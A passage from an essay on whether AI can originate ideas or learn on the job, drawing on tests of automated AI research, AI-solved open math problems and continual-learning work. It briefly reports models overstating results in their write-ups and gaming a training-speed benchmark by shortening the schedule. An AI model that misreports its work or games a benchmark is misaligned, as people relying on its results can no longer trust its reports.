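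*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent something. Epoch AI chose a training method from a recent paper that the models had never seen, then asked them to find their own method that improved results as much. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model learn from its own mistakes. In ordinary reward training, a model gets little more information than whether an attempt passed. In SDPO, it also gets feedback such as an error message. The feedback changes the words the model would choose, and training then teaches it to choose those words without the feedback.

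The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

Two newer models already had SDPO in their training data. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that the difficulty was partly in coming up with the idea and partly in making it work.

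One method is too little evidence to conclude much about originality. Epoch picked a paper that had succeeded, and most human researchers given the same task would presumably also fail to match it. SDPO is also arguably a recombination, since self-distillation (in which a network learns from its own outputs) and policy optimization (a form of reinforcement learning) were both already familiar. If combining them counts as originating, then recombining and originating differ in degree.

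Other tests on AI research have had mixed results. In one contest, entrants try to train an image-recognition network as quickly as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly "shallow" changes, and every run of both models eventually shortened the training schedule. Claude Fable, a newer model, added new ideas to a stronger starting point.

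*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically tested models' ideas and built on the best ones. It found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the group-scoring method DeepSeek had used. When the researchers instead trained a model with reinforcement learning to have better ideas, the average idea improved but the best ones didn't, because the model settled on simple ideas that usually worked. Rewarding success can therefore make a model less likely to try riskier ideas.

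### What the mathematics shows

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence against the rule. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

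Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. A sceptic might have expected AI to find mostly counterexamples, because a computer can look for them by trying millions of cases. To disprove a claim about every shape, for instance, it needs only one shape that breaks the claim, while a proof has to cover every shape, which usually takes an idea.

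A separate set of results gives nearly the same figure. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. The papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. Each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on more than 90% of them.

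One of the papers gives a faster way to calculate the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method dates from 1965, and the number of steps it takes grows like n log n, where n is the length of the signal. The new method takes very slightly fewer steps for long enough signals. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but he writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and thinks mathematicians who understood those ideas could do new things with them.

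Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in an article on the hype of summer 2026 that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked, though they wrote before the autumn's proofs. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On that view, much of a mathematician's work would remain even if AI proved every theorem on the list.

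Wolf can also reply that people had posed all these problems, and that the essay was about asking new questions rather than answering existing ones with proofs. That is a fair reading, but it makes the rule much narrower, as Frey and Osborne did with theirs in 2023. Most working scientists spend far more time answering questions than posing revolutionary ones.

The narrower claim can still be tested. It would be wrong if AI introduced a definition or posed a question that human mathematicians widely took up within a few years without being told its source. For AI research, Epoch could repeat its test with 20 unseen papers and give human teams the same assignment. The rule's supporters say that AI lacks an ingredient, but they haven't described it precisely enough for anyone to check whether a system has it. Their evidence in machine learning research comes from current performance. The claim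 that AI can only rearrange known ideas no longer looks tenable in mathematics.

### AI cannot learn on the job as a person does

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that large language models (LLMs) "don't get better over time the way a human would". He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work about five out of ten, and his corrections didn't improve their later work.

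Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing a bad note and adjusting. If each student instead got one attempt and then left, and the teacher gave the next beginner written notes on what went wrong, no notes would be good enough to teach anyone to play. Patel thought users were in the teacher's position, because a model begins each session with the same abilities and whatever instructions the user has written.

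His description was accurate. After a company releases a language model, the strengths of its connections normally stay fixed until the next round of training. What the model picks up during a conversation exists only in the text it is working from, and it can hold only a limited amount of text. If an agent reads and writes 200,000 words a day and its model can hold 750,000, the model runs out of room on the fourth day. The software then has to discard or summarise earlier material.

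New training tends to damage a model's old knowledge, which complicates the obvious solution of continuing to train it while it works. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. The same connections store many things, so an adjustment that helps with one can spoil another.

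METR found that AI performed like an outside contractor on some of METR's code, while the staff who maintained that code were much faster. This suggests that on-the-job learning matters a lot, because the contractors weren't necessarily worse programmers but didn't know the code. A model that can't retain what it learns may have the same disadvantage each time it starts work, even if it is very capable.

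Notes have worked better than the saxophone story implies. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford gave GPT-4o a file for saving useful methods between problems, without changing the model's connections. In one test, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% because it wrote a short program to solve the puzzles and saved the program for later use.

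But that was a lucky case, because a program is easy to write down, unlike a feel for what an editor likes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes, which gives a rough measure of how much is lost by relying on notes, even over a single game.

Researchers have also reduced the forgetting. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts, then retested it on questions it could previously answer. After ordinary training, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small part of its memory most relevant to the new facts, it learned about as much and the score fell by 11%. Facts are simpler than skills, but early in 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation, the idea behind SDPO, to teach one model several skills in turn with little loss of the earlier ones.

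At least one company already trains a model continually on its users' behaviour. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it updated its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. However, it learned from hundreds of millions of requests a day, whereas a new employee can learn from one remark by a manager. Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is quick and easy to record, so this success also fits verifier's law.

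Patel's rule is that AI lacks the ability to learn on the job, which is a more definite gap than a lack of originality. It resembles the narrow-task rule's claim that AI needs many examples, since the main difference between Cursor's model and a new employee is how much each learns from a single correction. Patel never thought the limit was permanent. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work, and even odds that by 2028 it would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. GPT-6 Astra can already fill in the tax return, but the task Patel described also includes finding out what belongs in it.

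If somebody supplies the ingredient, the effect on jobs could be sudden. A company could combine what thousands of copies of a model had learned in different offices and give it to all of them, which it can't do with people's experience. Patel made this point himself, so his rule is a poor reason to expect gradual change.

An employer could test the rule by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same manager and corrections. The agent's notes would count as learning, but engineers wouldn't be allowed to build special training for it. The rule would be wrong if, across several kinds of job, the agent's work improved as much as the employee's between the first week and the last.
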